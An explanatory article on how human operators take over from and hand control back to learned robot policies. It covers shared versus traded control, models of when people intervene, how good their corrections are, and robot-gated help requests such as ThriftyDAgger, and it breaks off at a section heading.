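# Human Takeover and Hand-back in Robot Control

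## How a person and a robot share control

Many robots and partly automated vehicles run on their own while a person watches. When the machine fails or is about to fail, the person takes control, fixes the problem and gives control back. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2025) traces research on control shared by people and robots back more than 40 years, with applications in manufacturing, surgery, assistive technology and semi-autonomous driving. In robot learning, the person's interventions also serve as training data for the program that moves the robot.

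### The intervention cycle

For example, a robot arm might have to lay a metal chain in a box, close the lid and tuck in the flaps. A learned program, the policy, turns camera images into arm movements, and an operator stands by with a hand controller. On one attempt, a loop of chain lands on the rim of the box, and the arm starts to close the lid on it. The operator takes over, lifts the loop inside and gives control back, and the policy finishes the job. The takeover is the moment control passes to the operator, and the hand-back is the moment it returns to the policy. The period in between is the intervention, and the operator's movements during it are the correction. A training program later uses a recording of the attempt to update the policy, and the arm uses the new version to pack the next boxes.

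Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, ran this cycle on a real two-armed robot, with chain packing as one of four tasks. The operator moves a virtual-reality controller to shift the arm from its current position. Each change of control clears the policy's queued movements so that the arm does not carry out an outdated plan. The software records at every time step whether the person or the policy produced the action. At the end of an attempt the operator confirms success, and only successful attempts enter the training set. Training runs in parallel and publishes a new version of the policy after every five successful attempts. The robot switches to the new version only between attempts.

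In another of the four tasks, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, 41 successful attempts took 21.6 minutes of robot time. The operator had control for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds. This figure may make the policy look better than it is, because the system discards failed attempts.

The recording's content matters as much as its length. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends linking the warning, the trigger, the takeover, the correction, the recovery and the outcome in one chain of events. If engineers save only the smooth movement after the takeover, a model trained on it may attribute the person's actions to the policy. The packing arm's log, for example, would show the lid closing neatly but not the loop on the rim.

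In the packing story, the operator notices the problem and decides to step in, which makes the system human-gated. In a robot-gated system, a monitor calls the operator. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a monitor that scores the camera view and the movement the policy proposes. It passes control to the operator when the scores fall outside calibrated limits and returns control once the policy's proposals look acceptable again.

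### Supervisory, traded and shared control

Engineers distinguished several ways of dividing control long before robots learned from data. In supervisory control, as described by Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a person gives a computer goals, constraints, plans and orders and monitors its reports of progress and difficulties, while the machine carries out the task with its own sensors. In traded control, only the person or the robot has control at any one time, and in shared control both act at once.

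The distinction between traded and shared control goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Control is shared when the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and traded when they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) points out that a car can combine the two. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control has traded away control of the speed, but shares control of the direction if the steering wheel also applies guiding forces while the driver steers. The paper does not count a warning alone as shared control, because the driver still decides and acts alone. It also excludes the computer that stabilises a military aircraft, because that computer does a job no pilot could do unaided.

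The three arrangements overlap. According to Hagenow and colleagues, early writers treated traded and shared control as kinds of supervisory control. The packing cycle fits that view because the operator supervises while the policy runs and trades control with it at each takeover. Some robots also let the operator and the policy share control. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) presents an arm with a dexterous hand that offers a full takeover for large repairs and a "copilot" mode for small ones. In copilot mode, the policy keeps working and the software combines the policy's commands with the operator's. The simplest systems combine commands by taking a weighted average.

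Researchers disagree on what "shared autonomy" and "shared control" mean. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) uses "shared autonomy" when the robot adjusts its own degree of autonomy and "shared control" when the human sets it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) treats shared autonomy as the newer name for shared control and includes systems that switch control entirely from one party to the other. Hagenow and colleagues, including Selvaggio, use the two terms interchangeably. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" when they mean traded control. In what follows, "shared control" and "shared autonomy" both mean that the human and the robot act at once, and "traded control" means that control passes entirely from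 one to the other, whatever a system's designers call it.

Researchers still disagree about whether shared or traded control works better, at least for cars. In a debate written up by de Winter and colleagues, one author favours shared control through a steering wheel that pushes back, because a driver who keeps steering stays involved and can catch the automation's errors when it reaches its limits. Another thinks traded control is more likely to make roads safer. An earlier review by de Winter and Dodou had found that shared control improved performance only slightly over manual driving, but its defenders reply that improving performance was never its purpose. The debaters end by agreeing that shared control does better in surroundings of medium complexity and traded control in simple ones.

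Labour costs also matter for a packing arm. An operator who shares control has to attend to one arm the whole time, whereas one who trades control can do other work between takeovers, perhaps with a second arm. This probably explains why the learning systems of 2025 and 2026 rely so much on takeovers.

### What a learned policy is

A policy maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and a rollout is one run of the policy, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. Policies are often first trained to imitate people. A person performs the task by teleoperation, moving the robot from a distance with a hand controller or a second pair of arms, while a computer records images and movements. Behavioural cloning then trains the policy to predict the person's action from what the robot sensed at that moment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic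 Control?* (2026) calls this method a standard approach to learning from demonstrations.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained policy that also takes a verbal instruction, such as "pack the chain". *RL Token* (2026) describes a typical VLA as having two parts. A vision-language model encodes the images, the instruction and the robot's posture, and a second module, the action expert, generates movements from that encoding by refining random noise step by step. Such models are trained on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations.

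Many policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. In the notation of *RA-VLA* (2026), the policy π takes the image V, the instruction L and the robot's state s at time t and returns h actions at once:

π(Vₜ, L, sₜ) = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁]

Gu and colleagues' policy predicts actions in chunks of 50, or about 1.7 seconds of movement at their 30 steps per second. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) notes that when a robot acts in chunks, it may have carried out part of a bad movement before the operator can see where it leads. The paper proposes a headset that displays the planned movement in the real workspace, so that the operator can take over before the robot carries it out.

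Reinforcement learning trains a policy on outcomes instead of examples. A reward is a number that scores a step, for instance 1 when the last flap is in place and 0 at every other step. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation or action, namely the expected sum

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without the discount, and with a single reward of 1 for success, the value is simply the chance that the box gets packed.

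### Why a learned policy needs a watcher

A cloned policy has training data only for situations that its demonstrators encountered. Suppose the arm sets the chain down two centimetres too far to the left. The demonstrators seldom did that, so the next camera image differs slightly from the training images, and the policy's prediction is slightly worse. The next movement pulls a loop onto the rim. No demonstration contains this situation, so the policy's output may now be quite unsuitable. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters when it acts. Compounding error is the resulting growth of mistakes, as each one makes the next situation less familiar. Theorists have bounded how fast the errors grow with the length of a task.

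More demonstrations help less than one might expect, because they add few examples of mistakes. A skilled demonstrator rarely drops the chain on the rim, for instance. Starting from the same policy, Gu and colleagues trained one version on new demonstrations and others on a comparable amount of robot time that included interventions. The versions trained with interventions made more progress on all four tasks, whether training ran during the session or after it. This comparison is only suggestive, because it used 20 rollouts per task on a single robot and did not repeat the training sessions.

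An intervention starts from a situation that the policy itself brought about, so it provides data that the demonstrations lack. *REVOLVE* (2026) lists human feedback as a remedy for both distribution shift and compounding error, but notes that most methods that use it still require an expert who monitors and intervenes continuously, explicit rewards, or a separate training pipeline.

### From hot cells to learned policies

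The first teleoperators kept people away from radiation. Sheridan recounts that around 1945, Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms that let an operator outside a "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Electric and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television soon allowed the operator to work from any distance, but distance introduced communication delays. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how much these delays disrupt remote manipulation, and operators of the lunar lander Surveyor met the same problem on a real mission. Supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan set out in 1967, works around the delay by having the person send a goal and a computer at the remote site make the moment-to-moment corrections. It also helped when there was no delay but the arm had to react faster than a distant human could to avoid a collision or a dropped object.

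Shared control began in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with systems that observed the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the commands to fit it. According to Hagenow and colleagues, "shared autonomy" followed about twenty years later with ROTEX, a German space robot that used its own sensors for fine work such as turning a shaft.

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to classify how people and machines divide work by level of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. Near the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Such a scale suits a machine that stays at one level, but the packing arm operates near the top while the policy runs and drops to the bottom at every takeover.

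The upper levels of automation created a problem for human operators. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine very high responsibility with "very little to do". Intermediate levels seemed like a way to keep these operators involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) studied them in a simulated control task, including how well the operator understood what was going on.

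Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published in three general robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. Shared control mainly improved the person's input in 111 of them, for example by steadying a surgeon's hand, and mainly saved the person's time in 31. Only 12 papers used traded control, while 32 blended the person's and robot's inputs. The review undercounts takeovers because its search required the phrase "shared control" or "shared autonomy", and robot learning researchers often call the same practice human-in-the-loop learning.

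*UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the development of that other literature from DAgger, in which an expert specifies what to do in the situations the policy reaches. HG-DAgger then let the human decide when to take over, and ThriftyDAgger based the decision on estimates of novelty and risk. Two later methods use the takeover itself as information. Sirius treats it as a sign of lost trust, and RLIF treats it as a penalty. In most of this work, the operator still watches the robot, decides when to intervene and performs the correction. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learned program decides when to intervene, chooses the corrective actions and returns control, with human takeover as a backstop. That backstop is still needed despite better policies. Hagenow and colleagues judge that robots running on generative models, including VLAs, remain brittle outside their training conditions.

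Driving researchers mostly study the person in this cycle, while robot-learning researchers mostly study the policy. De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, and another of 189 studies of the warnings that call them back. In robot learning, Gu and colleagues judge their system by rollouts in which no one may intervene. Many studies have few participants even in shared control, where the person is half of the system. Of the 195 shared-control papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among those with more than two was ten. Evidence about human reactions therefore comes largely from cars, and it needs care when applied to robot arms, because a packing arm can often stop and wait for its operator, which a car at motorway speed cannot safely do.

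## When people decide to take over, and how well they correct

In a human-gated system, the operator's judgement determines when a takeover happens and how good the correction is. Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so robot-learning researchers develop most training methods on simulated operators, which need a rule for when to take over and a program that supplies the corrections. A method that does well in simulation may work less well in practice if real people take over at different moments or correct less skilfully.

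### Models of the human gate

The human gate is a function that takes the recent history of a rollout and returns the probability that the operator intervenes now. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) writes it as g(τ), where τ holds the robot's last few situations and actions. At each step, the robot carries out the operator's action with probability g(τ) and the policy's action otherwise. Models of the gate differ in what information from τ they use.

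The simplest simulated operators decide whether to take over based only on the robot's current situation and action. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. For the packing arm with a loop of chain on the rim, lifting the loop has a high Q and closing the lid has a low one. The simulated operator takes over when the robot's current action has a much lower Q than the action a reference policy would choose. RLIF, the method that treats a takeover as a penalty, uses simulated operators of this kind.

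A real operator rarely knows what the robot is about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore give the operator a mental model of the robot, a guess at its next action. They illustrate the idea with a household robot that moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. An onlooker who expects a collision will probably step in, but the same onlooker may let a plastic jar take its chances. Their gate is a probit model, a standard tool for describing yes-or-no choices:

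P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

Here a is the action the operator would take, a′ is the action the operator expects from the robot, E is the average over the operator's guesses about a′, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5, large positive numbers into nearly 1 and large negative ones into nearly 0. Suppose the operator's own action is worth 2.0 and the effort is 1. If the robot's expected action near the glass jar is worth 0.2, the bracket is 0.8 and the takeover probability is 0.79. With a plastic jar, the expected action might be worth 1.5, so the bracket is −0.5 and the probability drops to 0.31.

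Under this model, steps without a takeover also carry information, because an operator who leaves the robot alone presumably expects it to do well enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık train the policy and the mental model together on both kinds of step. In four simulated tasks, their method came first or tied for first after 15 episodes of supervision. But the simulated operators followed the same probit rule that the method assumes, so the tests provide little evidence about whether people follow it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, similarly object that MILE uses a model of the human decision without evaluating whether it reflects how people decide.

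A third kind of gate adds up small errors. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models an operator who keeps a running total of the robot's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. If a car drifting off its line adds 0.2 to the total at every step, an attentive driver with a threshold of 1 takes over at the sixth step, and a distracted driver with a threshold of 3 takes over at the sixteenth. A single serious error can exceed either threshold immediately.

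### What real operators responded to

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared such assumptions with the behaviour of eight people, all familiar with teleoperation. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm on three tabletop tasks, for a total of 24 runs, about 2,000 attempts and roughly 200,000 recorded steps. Participants watched one camera view of the workspace and one of the gripper, and took over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for movement in three dimensions. The policy was learning throughout, so the recordings include both its clumsy early behaviour and its more competent later behaviour. For each task, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a reference policy and a value function, and judged every action against them.

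By that standard, the robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, when people intervened as when they left it alone. A gate based only on the current action therefore has almost no information for distinguishing the two cases. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished them much better. People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen, and this held for every participant and every task.

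The researchers turned this finding into a gate with two levels:

g = α if V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and g = β otherwise

V(sₜ) is the value of the current state, k is the number of steps the operator looks back, and δ is the least progress the operator will accept over those steps. The probability of takeover is α when progress is below δ and β otherwise, with α higher than β. In an invented example, the value during a rollout is 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.42, 0.42, 0.41, and the operator looks back three steps and expects a gain of at least 0.05.

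| Step | Value now | Value three steps earlier | Progress | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 | β |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 | β |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.07 | β |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 | α |

The arm has more or less stopped improving by step 5, but the takeover probability doesn't rise until step 7, because the earlier gains count in the arm's favour until then.

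When the researchers fitted this gate to their recordings, the best setting looked back nine steps and had a threshold of −0.158. A stall alone therefore never triggers the higher probability, because the value has to fall by about 0.16 over those nine steps. In these tasks the value is roughly 0.99 raised to the number of steps still needed, so a fall from 0.41 to 0.25 means the goal has moved almost 50 steps further away. That seems more like a dropped object than a hesitation. So although the curves fit the description that people take over when progress stalls, the fitted gate comes closer to describing takeover after a setback.

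The fitted gate also predicts only weakly when people will intervene. On recordings not used to fit it, the gate flagged 60.6% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its flags matched real interventions. The corresponding figures were 44.9% and 11.4% for a gate based on the current action, and 8.4% on both measures for a random gate with the right overall frequency. Progress helps predict interventions, but most of what prompts a particular person to intervene at a particular moment remains unexplained.

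The instructions may also explain part of the result. According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or not making enough progress. If the researchers gave them that criterion, the participants were partly following instructions. The sample was also narrow, with eight experienced people using a simulator, where mistakes break nothing. Someone standing beside a real arm and a glass jar might intervene much sooner.

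The choice of gate still matters in practice. In a second experiment, four people supervised six training methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by final success rate. Simulated operators with the progress gate produced the same ranking, while those with the other gates produced different ones. HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, did better with operators that react to single bad actions, and a reinforcement-learning method that adds corrections to its training data did better with operators that intervene at random. A team that simulates the wrong kind of operator could therefore pick the wrong method. The matching ranking is weak evidence that the progress gate can stand in for people in general, because it covers only six methods and four people.

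### Whether the history matters everywhere

Wang and colleagues used a much larger data set, recorded with a real robot arm. Each of 120 people spent an hour watching the robot put blocks of four shapes into holes of matching colour, and could grasp the gripper at any time and push it where they wanted. The recordings contain 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. The robot followed prepared movements, some of them slightly off target or aimed at a hole of the wrong colour, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its success.

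The researchers trained a network to predict whether and when a person would first correct the robot in each episode. Its seven inputs described the movement up to each moment, including how directly the gripper was heading for the goal, how steady its velocity was and how efficient its path was. This network predicted corrections better than a version that received only path efficiency, the measure used in earlier models of correction. The researchers conclude that people respond to several aspects of movement and that their decisions depend on the movement's history. The comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second, because both versions received the whole history.

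Leaving out the distance to the goal improved predictions for all but the latest corrections, while leaving out the direction of movement worsened them at some stages. These results fit poorly with the progress gate, but the difference between the tasks may explain them. An arm moving smoothly toward the wrong hole has not stalled, but its direction shows an onlooker that it is going wrong. When a learning policy fumbles with an object, there is no such clue, so the onlooker has to wait to see whether it makes progress.

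### What the timing reveals about the goal

The moment of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. Suppose the arm is carrying a red block and passes over one hole without any reaction from the person, who then grabs the gripper as it nears a second. A correction at that moment would be likely if the goal were a third hole and unlikely if it were the second. Wang and colleagues make this calculation for every point on a one-centimetre grid around the board. They ask how probable a correction at the observed time would be if the goal lay at that point, and combine the answer with a prediction from the place where the person grasped the gripper and the direction of the first push:

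P(goal | time, push) ∝ P(time | goal)ʷ · P(push | goal)¹⁻ʷ

The weight w was 0.8, so timing counted for more than the push.

When based only on the start of the correction, the estimate that combined timing and push came closer to the true goal than an estimate from either one alone. A robot could use this early estimate to help before the person has finished. The advantage disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, where the combined estimate did worse than the push alone. Many people waited until then, when the gripper was usually already close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the correction was over, because people let go of the gripper almost exactly where the block belonged. A task with several constraints, where the end point reveals less about the goal, would be a harder test of the idea.

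### How good the corrections are

Training methods that copy corrections assume the operator does the right thing after taking over. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this by comparing the human's action with the action the robot would have taken in the same situation. The human action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

A second measure divides the number of steps needed to finish after a given action by the number needed after the best action. The reference policy scores 1 by definition. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. This difference is expected, because a person making a correction starts from a bad position they didn't create, possibly with the gripper at an odd angle. Measured from start to finish, 83.0% of interventions made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30.1% left the robot further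 from its goal than it had been at the takeover.

These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they are. The standard is a value function learned by reinforcement learning. Such a function is least reliable in situations the reference policy rarely reached, which may include those where the robot needs help. It may also undervalue a sound strategy that the reference policy never used. The high score for ordinary demonstrations suggests that some of the gap reflects human style.

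Style also matters because a person and a policy may solve the same task in different ways. Each run's final policy often selected a different action from the one the human had chosen in the same situation, and the policy's action had the higher value. Both the people and the final policies succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An operator who cannot see the policy's overall plan may interrupt one workable solution with part of another, and a policy that copies such corrections might end up with two half-learned grasps. The paper's training method therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to explore.

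### Novice and expert supervisors

All eight participants in that study already knew how to teleoperate a robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some background in robotics or AI, and five experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Each tunnel contained a planned failure, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck, and everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The simulation then stopped. The researchers later ran it forward with and without the intervention and measured how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

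Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot standing still beside a wall. More experienced people waited because they had seen the robot free itself before. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds, explaining that the robot sometimes recovers on its own in that time. An experienced operator who stepped in wondered afterwards whether waiting a little longer would have made it unnecessary.

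Waiting before taking over appears to have helped. The robot covered more ground after experienced and intermediate operators intervened than after novices did or when it was left alone. Help from novices made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and some of it reduced the area covered. Timing was only part of the reason, because experienced operators also pointed the robot away from the trouble spot, while the others often turned it the wrong way, in one tunnel straight into a narrow passage. Novices were unaware of the difference and rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.17 for the intermediate one, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable ratings.

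In the third tunnel, the robot did better on its own than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the mission, when it turned back into a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants noticed this mistake, and most had already used their single intervention when the robot did not need it.

The study has only five experienced operators, and participants could intervene only once per tunnel, so they could not correct an early mistake. The reported tests use degrees of freedom that treat the 108 runs as independent, although 27 people contributed four each, and the robot's unaided performance seems to rest on one run per tunnel. The order of the groups is plausible, but the p-values look too optimistic.

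One strength of the design is that it can show what the policy would have done without a takeover. Records from real robots lack this information because a takeover ends the robot's own attempt. Suppose the operator of the packing arm takes control whenever a loop of chain comes near the rim. The log will fill with apparent failures, some of which the policy would have corrected a second later. A training program that treats each takeover as evidence of a bad action then learns to avoid actions that were fine. Only a simulator, or an operator who deliberately holds back, can show how many of the takeovers were unnecessary.

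### Late takeovers

Holding back also has risks. Zhu and colleagues studied delay in human experts who supervised cars in a simple driving simulator. The experts often took over late without meaning to. Sometimes they did not react in time, and sometimes they watched a small mistake grow while they waited to see whether the car would recover. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

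Late takeovers also make poorer training data. A driver who takes the wheel just before hitting a tree teaches the policy to avoid trees but gives it no example of how to stay on the road. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections for a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert so that they could control the delay. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Runs that ended early, for instance in a fall, were about three times as common with long delays as with short ones.

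Their remedy is to ask operators to rate how late each takeover was on a four-grade scale, from a minor slip to a crash that the operator could no longer prevent. Operators can do this after the session. The training program then learns a penalty for every action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover must have a higher penalty than one that did not, provided the operator was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. Finally, the program trains the policy to copy the corrections and to avoid high-penalty actions everywhere, including in the moments before a takeover, for which it has no human example.

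Policies trained this way, with more than 2,200 human interventions, crashed or left the road in 34% of runs on a simulated four-lane highway, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. An older method, which marks the moments just before each takeover as bad, failed in every run. The advantage over HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and smaller again at an intersection (40% against 45%), where the two methods completed the turn about equally often. Some of the highway gain came from extra recordings of unsupervised crashes, and without them the failure rate was 50%. The failure rate rose to 58% when the information about the delay was coarser, so the method depends on operators who can judge how late they reacted.

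Zhu and colleagues also assume that operators become slower as the policy improves because they trust it more, so they raised the target delay during data collection. Wang and colleagues report the opposite from their earlier analysis of the block-sorting study, where people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. Perhaps a capable-looking robot raises expectations, so that small deviations stand out. Driving in traffic and sorting blocks differ in too many ways to treat either pattern as general.

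How long an operator should wait before taking over depends mainly on how much harm the delay could do. A tracked robot stuck against a tunnel wall loses only a few seconds while the operator learns whether it can free itself. A car crash or a broken glass jar may be impossible to undo. For a packing arm, the right wait changes within a single task, because a loop of chain on the rim does no harm until the lid comes down.

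### Seeing the movement in advance

Much of this dilemma arises because the operator doesn't know what the robot will do next. PHIL, the headset system from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, shows the predicted path of the two gripper tips 1.5 seconds ahead and refreshes it every half second. The operator holds a trigger to take over when the path looks wrong and releases it when the path looks right again.

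The policy keeps making predictions while the operator has control, and the headset keeps showing them. Each prediction the operator does not accept becomes the rejected half of a pair. The other half is the next 30 actions the robot executes from the same situation, most of which are the operator's. The system leaves out the last prediction before the hand-back, since the operator evidently found it acceptable. A two-second takeover yields about three pairs.

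Training then pushes the policy toward the executed chunk A⁺ and away from the rejected chunk A⁻. Let ℓ(A) be the policy's ordinary imitation loss, a number that is low when the policy reproduces chunk A well. For each pair the training program computes

Δ = ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺) and the preference loss −log σ(bΔ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b sets how sharply the loss reacts. If the policy reproduces both chunks equally well, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If bΔ rises to 2, the loss falls to 0.13. The program adds this loss to the usual imitation loss on the original demonstrations, so that the policy does not forget them.

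The researchers tested PHIL on a real arm with four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. They trained policies from scratch on 3 to 30 demonstrations, then added five episodes of corrections. Average success was 30.0% before the corrections, 44.0% after HG-DAgger and 70.3% after PHIL. HG-DAgger reached 57.8% and PHIL reached 76.9% on three of the tasks with a VLA called X-VLA.

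PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in two ways in this comparison, since its operators acted earlier and its training also used the rejected predictions. A further experiment, with the fewest demonstrations per task, separated the two. Averaged over the four tasks, at 25 rollouts each, success came out as follows, from a starting point of 16%:

| Training method | Late corrections, no headset | Early corrections, with headset | Two early and three late episodes |
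|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| PHIL | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Early takeover alone helped little, since HG-DAgger did almost equally well with early or late corrections. It helped a great deal when combined with the preference training. The results in the last column are harder to explain. HG-DAgger did best with a mixture of early and late corrections, nearly matching PHIL, but the mixture severely harmed PHIL's training. Each figure comes from only five correction episodes, so some of this could be chance, but PHIL did worse with the mixture on all four tasks.

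The timing of the corrections also affected how the trained policies moved. For each kind of correction, the researchers examined 120 successful rollouts of HG-DAgger policies and counted unnecessary recoveries, such as backing off and trying again when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, while those trained on early corrections made 21. A late correction usually begins with a retreat from the error, and a policy trained on many retreats may retreat without cause. But a robot needs to retreat when it has made a mistake, which may be why HG-DAgger did best with a mix of early and late corrections.

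## When the robot asks for help

Constant watching wastes most of an operator's time, as in Gu and colleagues' screwdriver task, and people still miss some mistakes and react too late to others. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds that human gating cannot work when a few people supervise many robots.

A robot-gated system's monitor computes a score at every step and calls the operator when the score crosses a limit. The score is only a proxy for what the designers care about, whether this attempt will fail without help. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the judgments that are easiest and quickest to obtain reveal the least about the task. Numbers that the policy already computes, such as its uncertainty, require almost no extra computation, but they describe the policy and only indirectly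 reflect what is happening to the chain and the box.

### What a monitor can measure

| Signal | What the monitor reads | What it computes | When it calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | The current situation | The spread among the actions that several versions of the policy propose | The spread is too wide |
| Estimated risk | The situation and the proposed action | One minus the estimated chance of success | The risk is too high |
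| Predicted disagreement with the expert | The situation and the proposed action | How likely the action is to differ from the expert's | The score is too high |
| Stalled progress | The video so far and the verbal instruction | How much of the task is complete, and the recent trend | The estimate drops or stops rising |
| Departure from the expert's region | The robot's state and the time since the start | The distance from the centre of the region the expert would occupy at that time | The distance is too large |

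The versions in an ensemble disagree more where demonstrations were scarce, so their disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is. But a familiar step can still be hard. For example, if every demonstration included tucking in a tight flap, all versions will propose much the same movement, and the monitor won't trigger a request for help even if that movement often fails.

A risk estimate can catch the tight flap, but the value function behind it may be badly wrong in situations unlike its training data. Hoque and colleagues point out a different weakness in predicted disagreement: a large difference from the expert may be harmless while the gripper crosses free space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

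A progress estimate reacts only once something has visibly gone wrong, and a camera may miss a loop of chain trapped under the lid. A monitor based on the expert's region will flag a sound but unusual solution as a problem. It can also miss a real problem if the robot's state doesn't include the object that slipped.

### ThriftyDAgger

With ThriftyDAgger, a robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. Hoque and colleagues first train several policies, each on a different random sample of human demonstrations. They measure novelty as the variance of the actions these policies propose, averaged over the components of the action. If three policies propose moving the gripper sideways by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 centimetres, the variance is about 0.007. If they propose −1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 centimetres, it is 1.5.

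The risk score uses a value function Q, here the discounted probability of reaching the goal:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Because of the discount, a high risk score can mean either that the robot is in danger or that the goal is far away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has a Q of 0.37 and therefore a risk of 0.63.

The monitor calls the operator when

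Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

The operator chooses α, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. The program then ranks the novelty scores and the risk scores of all situations the robot has visited, and sets the novelty limit δ and the risk limit β so that a share α of the scores lies above each. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 recorded steps, 100 novelty scores exceed δ and 100 risk scores exceed β. Since either score can trigger a call, the total share of steps with calls can approach 2α. In the main experiment, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

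The budget limits the number of calls and leaves their length open. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

B = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers in an episode, L the time lost in switching to the operator and back, and I the length of an intervention. Limiting C makes most sense when L is large, for instance because the operator has to put down other work. After each episode, the program retrains the policy on the operator's actions and the value function on everything recorded.

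The main experiment used a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the researchers ran each policy 100 times without help:

| Training method | Who or what triggers a takeover | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No takeovers | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | The person | 57 |
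| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Risk | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Novelty | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger's successful training episodes also contained more human actions than HG-DAgger's, 44 on average compared with 20, so better timing may not explain its whole lead. The amount of data cannot explain the whole lead either, because the version of ThriftyDAgger without novelty collected 35 human actions per episode but reached only 49 successes. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

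Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help, while with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots. They completed an average of 9.2 robot tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Letting the robot decide when to ask for help therefore did not improve results by itself. SafeDAgger requested help 22 times per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and participants completed fewer tasks with it than with HG-DAgger.

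### AIM

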